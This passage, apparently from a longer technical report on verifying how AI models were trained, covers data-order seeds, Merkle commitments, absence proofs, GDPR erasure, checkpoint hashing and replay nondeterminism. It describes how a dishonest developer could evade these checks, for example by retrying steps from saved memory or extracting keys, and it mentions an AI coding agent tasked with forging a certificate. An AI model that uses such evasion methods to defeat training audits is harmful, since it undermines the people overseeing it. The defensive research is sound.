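
The developer can still try many seeds. It can choose from about 4.3 billion values of s_rand, and it can get more seeds by adding a space to a document. But if the hash function behaves like a random one, as Choi and colleagues assume, the developer has no better way to get a convenient result than to try seeds one at a time. It can try only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, because the number of orders for 2.5 billion sequences has about 22 billion digits.

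The argument about starting weights is less rigorous. Choi and colleagues argue informally that training a large network can produce a huge number of different final models depending on its starting weights, so a developer would have to try an infeasible number of random starts to find one that ended near a given model. They point out that the argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same final weights from any start. They leave open exactly which conditions a network has to meet for the argument to hold.

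The verifier needs only the digests of the data to recompute the seed, so it can do this check while the data stay secret. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree, in which case the seed could be

s = H( R ‖ s_rand )

where R is the root. The tree must hold the sequences in their initial order, because the training order does not exist until the developer has computed R. The verifier can then work out for itself which leaves belong to any step.

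Recomputing the seed shows the order in which the developer should have used the training data. To find out whether the developer followed it, the verifier has to test the checkpoints, for example with Choi and colleagues' memorization tests. These tests can only show whether the developer used an item in the correct segment of training, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data.

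The method also does not stop a developer from inserting undeclared batches between the declared ones while following the prescribed order. Choi and colleagues treat this as a separate attack, which needs other tests.

The method also has a practical drawback, because the developer has to finalize its dataset before training starts. Many developers prefer to save their best data for the end, or to change the mixture when they see how the run is going. The method allows a planned sequence of stages if the order within each stage is random. For an unplanned change, the developer can treat the new data as a second dataset with its own seed.

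### Data that does not exist before training

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model produces the next attempts. Because this data is generated during the run, the developer has no list of it to hash at the start. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning for this reason.

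Model-written text is a problem only if the model being trained writes it during the run. If an older model wrote a million practice problems beforehand, the developer can commit to them like any other documents and include them in the seed. The developer should also record which model wrote them and what instructions it was given.

For data that arrive in instalments, Choi and colleagues propose a new seed for each one. The developer receives dataset Dᵢ, computes the seed s(Dᵢ, s_rand), uses it to shuffle the data and trains on them before seeing the next dataset. This works only if each instalment is so large that the developer can't try all the orders. Reinforcement learning often uses small batches and few updates per batch, so the seed may give little or no protection. If an instalment had eight of the model's attempts at a task and the developer used them in two updates of four, it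 could test all 70 ways to divide them. If it used all eight in a single update, their order would make no difference, because the update combines the contributions of the whole batch.

A more basic problem is that the developer knows the current weights when it fixes each batch, which is what it needs to craft data that push the weights in a chosen direction.

Committing batch by batch is still worthwhile. Before each update, the developer can add an entry to a hash chain that commits to the tasks, the model's attempts, their scores and the weights that produced the attempts. If the verifier receives each entry during the run, the developer can't later delete an attempt in which the model learned to write malware, or change the score that rewarded it, so any forgery has to happen during the run. But the chain does not show that the model produced the attempts, or that the developer committed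 to all of them.

The tasks usually exist beforehand, so the developer could restore part of the protection by hashing the list of tasks to get a seed. The seed would set the order of the tasks and the random numbers with which the model chooses its words. Each attempt would then follow from the weights, the task and the seed, apart from small differences between computers, so a verifier could spot invented attempts by regenerating some of them. Choi and colleagues did not test this method, and they leave defences for this kind of training to future work. The method would fail where the attempts depend on live websites or human judges, because the verifier can't rerun those and would have to rely on the developer's record of what they returned.

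### Proving that a document was not used

An author may want proof that a developer did not train on her book. An ordinary Merkle tree can't prove this unless the developer opens every leaf. The North Korean escrow solved a similar problem by including an empty leaf for every unused point on the map. For training data, document digests can serve the same purpose as map coordinates.

Suppose a tree holds eight documents, sorted by digest, and the digests begin with 08, 17, 23, 41, 56, 62, 79 and 90. The digest of the author's book begins with 47. The developer opens the neighbouring leaves 41 and 56. If the tree is correctly sorted, the book is not in it, because its leaf would have to lie between these two.

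This simple version has two weaknesses. The verifier can't tell from two leaves that the developer sorted the rest of the tree correctly, and it learns the digests of two other documents. Meiklejohn and colleagues address the first weakness by building a tree in which an item's value determines its path from the root. To prove that the book is absent, the developer follows the book's path as far as it exists in the tree and shows that the branches from there lead only to other values.

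To hide the other documents, they fill each leaf with a salted digest and give each document a secret position. The developer draws a secret key k and publishes gᵏ, where g is a public element of a mathematical group in which nobody can practically work out k from gᵏ. The position of document D is

position(D) = H( H₁(D)ᵏ )

where H₁ is a hash function whose outputs are elements of the same group. This is an example of a verifiable random function. Positions look random to everyone else, but the developer can prove that it used the published key to compute a particular one. When the author presents her book, the developer computes its position, proves that the position is right, and then shows either the leaf there or that the place is empty. The author has to show the developer the text, but she learns nothing about the other documents.

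Meiklejohn and colleagues built such a tree for 100 million entries in 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. At that rate, the invented run's 20 billion documents would take between five and six hours, provided that the tree could be kept on disk. The researchers kept their tree in memory, which limited it to 100 million entries, but they expect disk storage to allow billions or tens of billions. They also suggest a more modest use, in which a company that adapts an existing image model with a few hundred pictures proves that it added no new copyrighted ones and leaves questions about the original model to its developer.

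An absence proof covers only the committed data, so it will still succeed if the developer trained on the book but left it out of the tree. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either checking the training itself or forming the commitment inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can provide evidence of which program it runs.

The proof also covers only an exact copy. If the developer's copy of the book has a different title page, an extra space or one corrected misprint, its digest is completely different, and the developer can truthfully prove that the author's version is absent. A dishonest developer could exploit this by changing one character in every document before committing. The model would learn almost the same thing from the altered text, but the developer could still prove that each original document was absent.

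Some of these copies are easy to catch if the developer converts the text to lowercase and removes spaces and punctuation before hashing, under rules agreed with the verifier. To catch excerpts, the developer could also hash short overlapping passages. Hashing a passage starting at every token would produce 640 TB of digests, but the developer could keep, for example, only the passages whose digests end in certain digits, which would select the same passages from any copy. These methods would still miss paraphrases and translations, which someone would have to find by reading or searching the text itself.

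In Sharma's protocol, a bank commits in advance to the customer records it has authorised for training, and an auditor checks every training sample against this list without seeing the records. An altered copy of an unauthorised record would also fail the check, because it is not on the list either. The check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per sample. For 2.5 billion sequences, this would come to 50 TB and about 130 days of computing, although many machines could share the work. Nobody has a list of approved text for most of the web, which is the harder obstacle.

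### Erasing a document after committing to it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require a developer to erase personal data, such as a web page about a private individual. A Merkle root is supposed to last for decades, but the developer can't remove a leaf without changing the root.

The developer can delete a document and its salt and keep only the leaf's 32-byte digest. The proofs for all the other documents still work because they use only that digest, not the deleted document. The seed that fixed the training order also stays checkable if the developer computed it from the root. However, the developer can no longer open the erased leaf.

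The main guidance on whether this is enough comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the national data-protection authorities. Its guidelines concern blockchains, which raise the same problem because they are shared ledgers that are very hard to alter. The EDPB regards a salted hash of personal data as personal data, even when the original data and the salt are stored elsewhere. Once the controller deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided that the hash function remains unbroken and the salt was well chosen and never leaked. Unsalted hashes are generally not enough on a public blockchain, since anyone with a copy of the erased page could check whether it matches the leaf.

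The EDPB is more definite about "perfectly hiding" commitments, such as Pedersen commitments, which reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. It considers such a commitment useless for recovering or recognising the data once the data and the secret values are gone. Its more cautious advice about hashes probably applies to a salted SHA-256 digest, because the digest hides the data only from attackers with limited computing power.

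Deleting the salt is harder if the developer derived all its salts from one key K, because anyone with K can recompute the deleted salt. If the developer derived them down the tree, it can destroy K and every other key on the path to the erased leaf, and keep the key for each branch that leaves the path. For a tree of 20 billion documents, the developer then stores at most 35 keys instead of one. If it derived each salt directly from K, it has to save all the other salts before destroying K.

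The document's text also remains in the token sequences. Deleting a whole sequence would erase parts of unrelated documents that share it, so the developer might give each document's portion its own salted digest, which would allow that portion to be deleted separately. After the deletion, a verifier could still no longer exactly rerun the training step that used the sequence.

The tree for absence proofs conflicts with erasure because it is designed to let the developer recognise a document when somebody presents it. Even after deleting the text and the salt, the developer can use k to compute the document's position in the tree and see that it is occupied. To prevent this, the developer would have to destroy k, and then it could not prove that any other document is absent.

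A developer could also avoid opening an incriminating document by falsely claiming to have deleted it at somebody's request. To guard against this, the developer could commit to a log that records the date, position and legal ground of each deletion, but no names. A verifier would have reason for suspicion if the deletions clustered in the part of the data it had asked about.

The guidelines also limit how long a developer can keep personal data when nobody has asked for its erasure. The developer must erase the data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has expired, and the EDPB does not accept the lifetime of a blockchain as a retention period by default. A developer that wanted to keep millions of web pages for twenty years in case a verifier asked for them would need a good justification. A law requiring it to keep the pages would help, just as EU rules against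 money laundering require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.

The verifier's position may be easier. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A root would probably be anonymous for a verifier that acts independently and holds nothing else. That could change if the verifier received the documents and salts, or if it handled the data on the developer's behalf, in which case anonymity would be judged from the developer's perspective. The consultation on the draft runs until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the wording may still change.

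## Committing the checkpoints

To let a verifier rerun the training between two checkpoints, the developer has to commit to the full training state at each one, not just the weights. The digest of that state must also be the same however the developer split the model across its chips.

### Why the weights are not enough

Many developers train with an optimizer called Adam. For every weight w, Adam keeps two running averages. One, m, follows the gradient g, which measures how the error changes with that weight, and the other, v, follows the square of g. With common settings, and leaving out some small corrections, one step is

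```
m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²
w ← w − η m / √v
```

where η, the learning rate, sets the overall size of the steps. Suppose the gradient for one weight has fluctuated around zero for a long time, so that m is 0 and v is 1, and the next gradient is 1. Adam then moves the weight by 0.1η. A verifier that had only the weights would have to start Adam afresh, and Adam's corrections for the missing history would move the weight by η, ten times as far. The rerun would go off course at its first step.

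*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists what ByteDance saves so that it can resume a training run. The large items are a 32-bit copy of the weights and the two values Adam keeps for each weight. The small ones are the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step number and the learning-rate schedule. The data position includes any tokens the program has read but not yet used.

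The three large items each take 4 bytes per parameter, 12 bytes in total, so one training state of the invented run takes 12 TB. The finished model would take only 2 TB in a common 16-bit format, but the developer can't continue training exactly from that copy. In bfloat16, for example, adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1, so small updates would disappear.

### One digest for a model on thousands of chips

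If the invented run divided its training state evenly, each of its 50,000 chips would hold 240 MB. Developers often change this division, for example when they remove faulty machines or move a model to a smaller cluster for testing. Wan and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 such changes on ByteDance's platform in six months.

If each chip hashed whatever it held, every change would produce a different root for the same model. Take a matrix of 16 weights:

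```
  1   2 |  3   4
  5   6 |  7   8
 -------+-------
  9  10 | 11  12
 13  14 | 15  16
```

Suppose a 4×4 matrix holds the numbers 1 to 16, filled row by row. If two chips split it by rows, the first chip hashes 1 to 8. If they split it by columns, the first chip hashes 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14, and gets an unrelated digest. Making each 2×2 quarter of the matrix a leaf of the Merkle tree solves this, because each chip holds two whole quarters under either split and the four leaves stay the same.

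A developer could apply this to a full training state as follows:

1. List all the tensors, which are the arrays of numbers that make up the state, in alphabetical order of their full names. Adam's values get names of their own.
2. Write every number in one format, such as 32-bit floating point with the least significant byte first, and in a fixed order, such as row by row.
3. Cut each tensor into tiles of fixed size, such as 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, and number the tiles by their position in the whole tensor.
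4. Hash each tile with its salt and a description: L = H(0x00 ‖ r ‖ name ‖ format ‖ shape ‖ position ‖ values). Any field whose length can vary starts with its length.
5. Combine the leaves in the listed order under one root.

Each chip hashes the tiles it holds, and chips exchange data only where a tile crosses the boundary between them. A tile takes about 4 MB, so the 12 TB state has about 2.9 million leaves, whose digests take 92 MB. The salts protect the parts that anyone could guess, such as Adam's values, which are all zero at the start of training.

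Engineers have already solved much of the layout problem so that a run can resume on a different number of chips. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) describes a format that stores each parameter whole, so that software can divide it in any way when loading. Wan and colleagues' system keeps the pieces separate but records where each one belongs in the full tensor. A developer could compute the leaves from either format.

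### What goes wrong if the format is left open

If a developer commits to its weights without specifying the format, even an honest one could no longer match its own commitment after converting its archive to another format, because the bytes would change. Most computers store the number 0.1 as the bytes CD CC CC 3D in 32-bit floating point and as CD 3D in bfloat16. Computers that put the most significant byte first store the 32-bit version as 3D CC CC CD.

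Padding causes similar trouble. Training software often adds unused rows to a matrix so that it divides evenly among the chips. A table for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens might have 50,304 rows on one chip and 51,200 on eight. If the developer hashed the padding, the digest would change with the number of chips. But if the hash excluded the padding and nothing fixed its contents, the training code could use those rows to carry information that the commitment did not cover. The agreed format should exclude the padding, and any rerun should start with the padding set to zero.

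Leaving the format unspecified also weakens binding. A matrix with two rows and eight columns can have the same bytes as one with four rows and four columns, so a digest of the bytes alone fits both. A developer would seldom gain from this directly, because weights read in the wrong shape usually make a useless model. The ambiguity is more useful as an excuse when an archive fails to match its digest. The developer could blame the byte order, the padding or a lost conversion script, and the verifier would find it hard to prove otherwise.

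### How developers sign finished models

Some developers already hash and sign the models they release. The usual standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer lists all the model's files with their digests, then signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the files are the ones the developer signed.

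*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the standard.

Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote the signing library and measured its speed. The library sorts the files by name, cuts large ones into 1 GB pieces to hash them in parallel, and then hashes the list of digests. The table gives their SHA-256 times on a server with 240 GB of memory.

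| Data | Size | Time to hash | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 seconds | 28.5 GB a second |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds | 1.6 GB a second |
| A single large file | 1 TB | 800 seconds | 1.25 GB a second |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 seconds | 1.2 GB a second |

Hashing slows sharply once the data no longer fit in memory and the server has to read them from disk. Disk speed therefore limits hashing for large models, and a faster hash function would not help much. At 1.2 GB a second, one server would need nearly three hours for the invented run's 12 TB. A developer can avoid most of this delay by hashing each tile while it is still in memory. But according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the library did not yet support hashing on graphics chips or across several machines.

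OMS also hashes files rather than tensors, so the digests change if a developer saves the same weights in 100 files instead of 50. This is not a problem for a finished model whose files stay the same, but it makes the standard a poor fit for checkpoints that the developer keeps splitting into files differently.

The larger gap is that a signature gives users no information about how the developer produced the model, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources and hardware. CoSAI describes signed statements of the form "model X has been generated by following process P with inputs I", and expects the library to support them in future releases. Such a statement would identify who made the claim, but it would not prove that the claim was true. Under CoSAI's approach, people who discover a false claim trust its author less.

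CoSAI also advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. The same reasoning supports committing to checkpoints during the run.

### Every saved checkpoint or every step

Hashing the checkpoints that a developer already saves adds little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues took 69 minutes to save a 1 TB file and another 13 to hash it, an increase of 19 per cent. Saving checkpoints more often is harder because of the time and storage it takes. Wan and colleagues found that saving a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 4,096 chips took 200 seconds on average, much longer than a training step. Saving the invented run's state after every step would also require 12 million TB of storage.

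The developer could instead compute a digest at every step and save the full state only occasionally. A million digests take 32 MB and commit the developer to every intermediate state between two saved ones. If a rerun fails to reach the committed end state, the verifier can find the first step where the digests differ and examine the data used there. This works only if an honest rerun reproduces the original numbers exactly, which takes preparation.

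The difficulty is computing the digests without slowing the training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports how long a computer with an Apple M3 chip took to hash the weights and Adam's values for models of several sizes. A model with 8 billion parameters took around 15 seconds, or about 6.4 GB a second. At that speed, one such computer would need 31 minutes to hash each state of the invented run, while a training step takes six seconds.

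Servers can share the work, however. If the 50,000 chips sat in 6,250 servers, each server would hold 1.9 GB of the state and could hash it in 0.3 seconds. If training paused during hashing, the run would take 5 per cent longer, or about three and a half days. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the state divides evenly and that every server has idle processors. Smaller runs have more state per server. A model with 2 billion parameters has 24 GB of state, and if it trained on two chips in one server, hashing would take almost four seconds a step.

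Arun and colleagues avoid hashing every step by adding checkpoints only where a dispute arises. A client hires two companies to run the same training, and each commits to a limited number of checkpoints. If the results differ, both companies rerun the stretch where their digests first differ, with finer checkpoints, and repeat this until a single step is left. With 100 checkpoints at each level, each company would rerun 10,000 steps and then 100 steps of the invented run, about 1 per cent of the original work. The finer digests are made during the dispute, and they are useful because a second company ran the same training independently. A lone developer that computed them years later would not have been bound by them during the run.

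*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the data to hash at each step. Its chain combines the previous digest with a hash of the latest change to the model, the learning rate, and details including a commitment to the batch. This saves a lot of work when fine-tuning adjusts only a few small added matrices. But in ordinary training every weight changes at every step, so the change is as large as the model.

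### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma published a faster method for ordinary training in September 2026. They wanted readers of scientific papers to be able to check how a model had been trained without repeating the work. A program runs beside the training code and writes a certificate with one record for each step. At every step, the program

1. records a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's values and a digest of the batch
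2. waits for the training code to carry out the step, then records the new weights and optimizer values in the same way
3. derives a random number from these entries, which selects about 1 per cent of steps for checking
4. reruns the step if it was selected, and compares the results
5. signs the record and links it to the previous one.

Committing is fast because the program hashes a summary, or sketch, of each weight matrix. To sketch a matrix W with n numbers in each row, the program multiplies it by a fixed random matrix Q, which has n rows and far fewer columns, l. The columns of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The program hashes the product, WQ, and combines the hashes for all the matrices into a single digest. For example, if n is 8,000 and l is 80, each row shrinks to 80 numbers, and the program hashes only 1 per cent as much data. The multiplication takes about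 160 operations per weight, compared with about 120 million for a training step of the invented run, so the extra work would be negligible.

Some changes δ to a row of weights satisfy δQ = 0 and so leave the sketch unaltered. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row, which is 81 in the example. Any l rows of Q are linearly independent, so the effects of changing l or fewer weights can't cancel out. A cheating developer therefore can't change just one weight without altering the sketch, and the more weights it changes, the more likely a random check is to find one of them.

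The optimizer's values go through a different hash, which mixes them with secret random multipliers. Two different sets of values have at most a one-half chance of giving the same result in each round of mixing, so 40 rounds would reduce the chance to about one in a trillion. The program discards the multipliers afterwards, so the hash suits a check during the run, but a verifier can't recompute it from a saved optimizer state ten years later. To keep its checkpoints usable for that long, a developer would have to commit to the full training state separately, for example with the tree of tiles.

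The records form a hash chain, and each entry is also signed. The program uses each signing key once, then hashes it to derive the next. Someone who stole the key for step 500,000 could forge later records but not earlier ones, because nobody can run the hash backwards.

The random number in each record depends on the recorded result, so the developer should not know in advance which steps the program will rerun. To limit overhead, the program copies the optimizer's values to the server's memory while the chips compute the step. If it selects the step, it recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. It then reruns the committed training code and compares the sketch and all the optimizer's values. The size of the code is also measured, because a developer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it.

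### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested insertions, substitutions and removals of training data. By rerunning 1 per cent of training steps, their system detected nearly all attacks that were large enough, according to earlier research, to affect a model's behaviour. The detection rates closely matched those predicted by their theory. Choi and colleagues' memorization tests did worse, especially against added data.

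In another test, Liu and Sharma trained a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen passages while trying to keep its sketch and ordinary behaviour the same. The sketches of all the resulting models still differed from the original by more than the threshold of about one part in 100,000. Liu and Sharma say that the system works for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They measured its overhead across that whole range, but the detection tests for which they give a model size used only 100-million-parameter models.

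The largest model had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two chips. The system increased its training time by at most 19 per cent and its memory use by at most 11 per cent. A 19 per cent slowdown would add 13 days to the invented run, but nobody can tell from a test on two chips what the slowdown would be on 50,000.

The detection results also depend on how the attacker distributes the data. Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly over the run. If the program reruns each step with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that k dishonest steps all escape is

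0.99^k

which is 37 per cent for 100 steps and 0.7 per cent for 500. A developer that added one undeclared document to each of 20,000 steps would almost certainly be caught. But a step of the invented run uses 20 million tokens, enough for all 20,000 documents at 1,000 tokens each. If the developer put them in a single step, it would escape 99 times in 100. Whether one step would teach the model much is another matter, but the gap grows with the batch size, and the largest developers use the largest batches.

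The formal guarantee is even weaker if the developer edits the weights directly and leaves the optimizer's values correct. If the developer chooses a change that the sketch misses, the program can detect it only by comparing the one weight that it picks at random when it reruns a step. With 81 altered weights in a trillion, that weight will almost never be one of them. The evidence that such edits can't do much harm comes from the experiments on small models, not from the proof.

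The certificate also reveals more than the salted commitments described earlier. It includes a hash of every overlapping run of tokens of a certain length so that readers can search for a passage, but this also lets anyone test guesses about the data. At 8 bytes each, the hashes would take up 160 TB for the invented run, twice as much as the data. A developer with secrets to protect would have to withhold the hashes and commit to them instead.

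### A trusted program on the developer's own machine

The scheme depends on the program that selects, checks and signs the steps. It runs on the developer's machine, so Liu and Sharma obfuscated it, scrambling the code to make its secret keys hard to extract. They assume the developer can't imitate the program, copy its code or modify it without spoiling the certificate. Their proofs take the program's soundness as given.

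The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent based on the model Kimi K3 and told it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours. Liu and Sharma did not commission a full professional security audit, and they claim only that the program is a reasonable boundary for the rest of the system, not that it is completely secure. Some of the checks also share a running Python process with the developer's own code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection of that process as best-effort.

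This may be enough to discourage an academic from cheating on a paper, but a state has far greater resources. It could have a team of specialists spend years on the program, running it in a simulated computer and inspecting its memory at every instruction. If the team extracted the keys, the state could forge a perfect certificate for a training run that never happened.

The developer might not even need the keys. Before a dishonest step, it could save a copy of the machine's entire memory, then run the step and see whether the program selected it. If so, the developer could restore the copy and retry with a slightly different batch until the step wasn't selected, and the verifier would see only that last attempt. Liu and Sharma guard against repeated attempts by changing the program's secret after each use, but restoring the memory would also restore the old secret.

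Liu and Sharma's proofs allow for replacing the obfuscated program with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that it ran a program correctly. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, but the proof would have to cover only the hashing and checking, not the training. Zero-knowledge proofs would stop a developer from modifying the program, but they hide secrets only from the verifier. Because the developer runs the calculation, it could still see which steps had been selected before it sent the record.

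Another option is to keep the keys in hardware. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip already found in most servers. The chip records digests of the server's software as it starts up, then ties the training code and data to the resulting weights. Extracting a key from a chip is generally harder than extracting one from a program, though a state with physical possession of the server could still try. The prototype covered only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it. Shavit's plan goes further by having the training chips record snapshots of the weights.

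Using the sketches only as commitments would be safer against a state. During the run, the developer would send the verifier a digest of each step's record and, at each saved checkpoint, a root for the full training state. The verifier would choose what to rerun only after receiving these, as in *SciCheck*. The reruns would take place on machines the verifier trusts, so the developer would gain nothing by breaking the obfuscated program.

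## Recording what a later replay will need

Two successive committed training states fix where a segment of training begins and ends. To compute the second state from the first, a verifier also needs the training program, its settings, its random numbers and details of the machines it ran on. If any of these is missing, an honest developer's record can fail the check, and the verifier will have trouble telling this failure from fraud.

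### Code, settings and random numbers

The developer should commit to both the source code and the compiled program that ran on the chips. Without the source code, a verifier could rerun a segment but would struggle to tell what the program did, for example whether it used data outside the committed batches. If the developer committed only to the source code, the verifier would have to recompile it and might get different instructions.

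In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.6-billion-parameter language model they trained at the company Gensyn so that outsiders could repeat any step exactly. In their example, a chip computing a × b + c can round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The compiler often makes this choice, which can change the last digit of the result.

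A written description can't replace the code in a replay. During development, Donaghy and colleagues found that an error in one routine was setting some gradients to zero. If they had kept the weights from that run, a verifier who wrote a correct version of the routine from a description would have got different weights. Liu and Sharma save the compiled update in a form that carries no state between steps, so its result depends only on the input weights, optimizer values and batch.

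The settings change during training, so the record must include their whole schedule. For Open-1B, the learning rate rose for 667 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak, while the batch size grew from 3.1 million tokens to 9.4 million. A verifier with only the initial settings would change the weights by the wrong amount.

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and, in some models, switch off parts of the network at each step. A verifier that starts partway through the run needs the generator's state to continue the sequence, so this state is part of the saved training state. The same seed also produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. For calculations on the chips, Donaghy and colleagues use a generator that computes the i-th number directly from the seed and i, which gives the same number everywhere.

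### The machines and how they shared the work

The record should name the exact model of chip and include copies of the libraries, drivers and firmware. A list of version numbers may not be enough. Arun and colleagues note that cuDNN, an NVIDIA library for neural networks, is closed-source, so a verifier without the right copy could not rebuild it. If the verifier then got a different result from the committed one, it could not tell whether the software or the developer's conduct was the cause.

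The verifier also needs to know how the developer split the model and the batches across the chips. Each chip computes gradients for its share of the data, and the chips then add their results. To repeat the sum exactly, the verifier needs the number of chips and the order of these additions. It can then repeat the step on far less hardware. Donaghy and colleagues trained on 48 chips in six servers, but their audit program runs on a single machine. It does the work of each chip in turn, adds up the results for each server, and combines the six totals in the same pairs as the original run.

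Changing the number of chips can also change the order of the data, because ordinary loading software then assembles different batches. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by putting all the data into one fixed stream before dividing it among the chips.

### Crashes, rollbacks and merged models

Long training runs are seldom continuous. Open-1B took 80,957 steps in seven stretches, each of which restarted from a saved checkpoint. The restarts repeated some steps, and Donaghy and colleagues checked each restart by comparing the digests of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. The program also skipped five updates whenever the gradients became unusually large, which happened twice. A verifier that did not know about the skipped updates would apply them, and its weights would not match the developer's from then on.

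If a developer abandons some steps and returns to an earlier checkpoint, it should keep the digests of the abandoned steps and record why it went back. Otherwise, the verifier may be able to replay the steps that were kept but can't account for the chip-hours spent on the abandoned ones. The developer should also log each manual change, such as an engineer lowering the learning rate, with the step number, the old value and the new one.

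Developers sometimes average the weights of several checkpoints to make a better model. No training step produces the averaged model, so a verifier that has only that model and one of the original checkpoints can't link the two by replaying training. The record must identify every checkpoint used and its share of the average, and each checkpoint needs its own training history.

### Why the same step can give different weights

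Even with a complete record, an honest replay may not produce the committed weights. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after almost every operation. The order of additions therefore matters. Suppose a computer kept three significant digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  →  100 + 0.4  →  100
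100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  →  100 + 0.8  →  101
```

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with the formats that AI chips use. Let a = 10.02, b = 13.162813186645508 and c = 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, (a + b) + c is about 23.3828144, while (a + c) + b is 23.3828125. The difference is only two millionths, but 23.3828125 lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers. When the program rounds to 16 bits, the first sum goes up to 23.390625 and the second goes down to 23.375:

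```
(a + b) + c    0100110111011001
(a + c) + b    0100110111011000
```

The two results differ in one bit. If this number were a weight in a checkpoint, the two versions of the checkpoint would have unrelated roots. The verifier could not tell from the roots whether one weight had changed slightly or the developer had trained a different model.

A chip splits a long sum into many parts and adds them in parallel, and different chip models split it differently. The order of addition can also vary between runs on the same chip. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes this variation largely to "atomic" additions, in which each part of the chip adds its result to the total as soon as that result is ready.

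Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip, with the same data order, seed and software. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training continued. The differences grow because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

### Accepting small differences

One remedy is to accept a replay that comes close enough. In *OVIG*, the verifier reruns a segment, then calculates gradients on the same batch at both its own final weights and the committed weights. It accepts the segment if the two sets of gradients differ by no more than limits measured beforehand in honest runs. The researchers measured these limits on nine NVIDIA chips and one from AMD. In their main test, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps. For one language model, the checks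 added 14.3 per cent to the total computation.

This method lets developers keep their fast, ordinary software, but because the digests won't match, they have to store the full committed state from both the start and the end of the segment for the verifier. The developer should also measure the honest variation while it still has the chips, and commit to the limits before training, as *OVIG* requires. The choice of limits matters because a dishonest developer can hide any change that stays within them. The *OVIG* tests covered much smaller jobs than the invented run, such as adapting an existing model with 4 billion parameters.

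### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for different chips to reach identical results. The developer trains with 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Two chips usually disagree only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes the difference. But sometimes a value lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down.

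The developer therefore logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for each value. For values near a boundary, the entry records which way the developer's chip rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way. Other values get "ignore". Because each entry has only three options, five entries fit into one byte.

The method worked for every pairing of the three chip types. The log took up 18 to 22 megabytes (MB) per step for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and 91 to 105 MB per step for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

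The storage would be prohibitive for a large run. The GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens a step, so the smallest log took about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 20 trillion tokens of the invented run would need about 700,000 terabytes, nearly 9,000 times the size of the training data. The true figure would be higher, because a larger model calculates more values for each token. In the test, the verifier had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times a step, so almost all of the log would go unused, but the developer can't predict which entries the verifier will need. A developer that still had the original chips might avoid storing the log by rerunning a segment when a verifier asked for its entries.

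Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will stay small enough for the method to work. They also point out that developers commonly train in low precision to save memory and computing, a saving this method gives up. A dishonest developer could also choose the rounding directions to suit itself. If it knew of 20 values in a step for which the verifier would follow the log, it could choose among 2^20, or about a million, results for that step. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all these results still come from the declared data and settings, and that rounding changes a model less than reordering its data does. They leave a full analysis of such manipulation to future work.

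### Fixing the order of every operation

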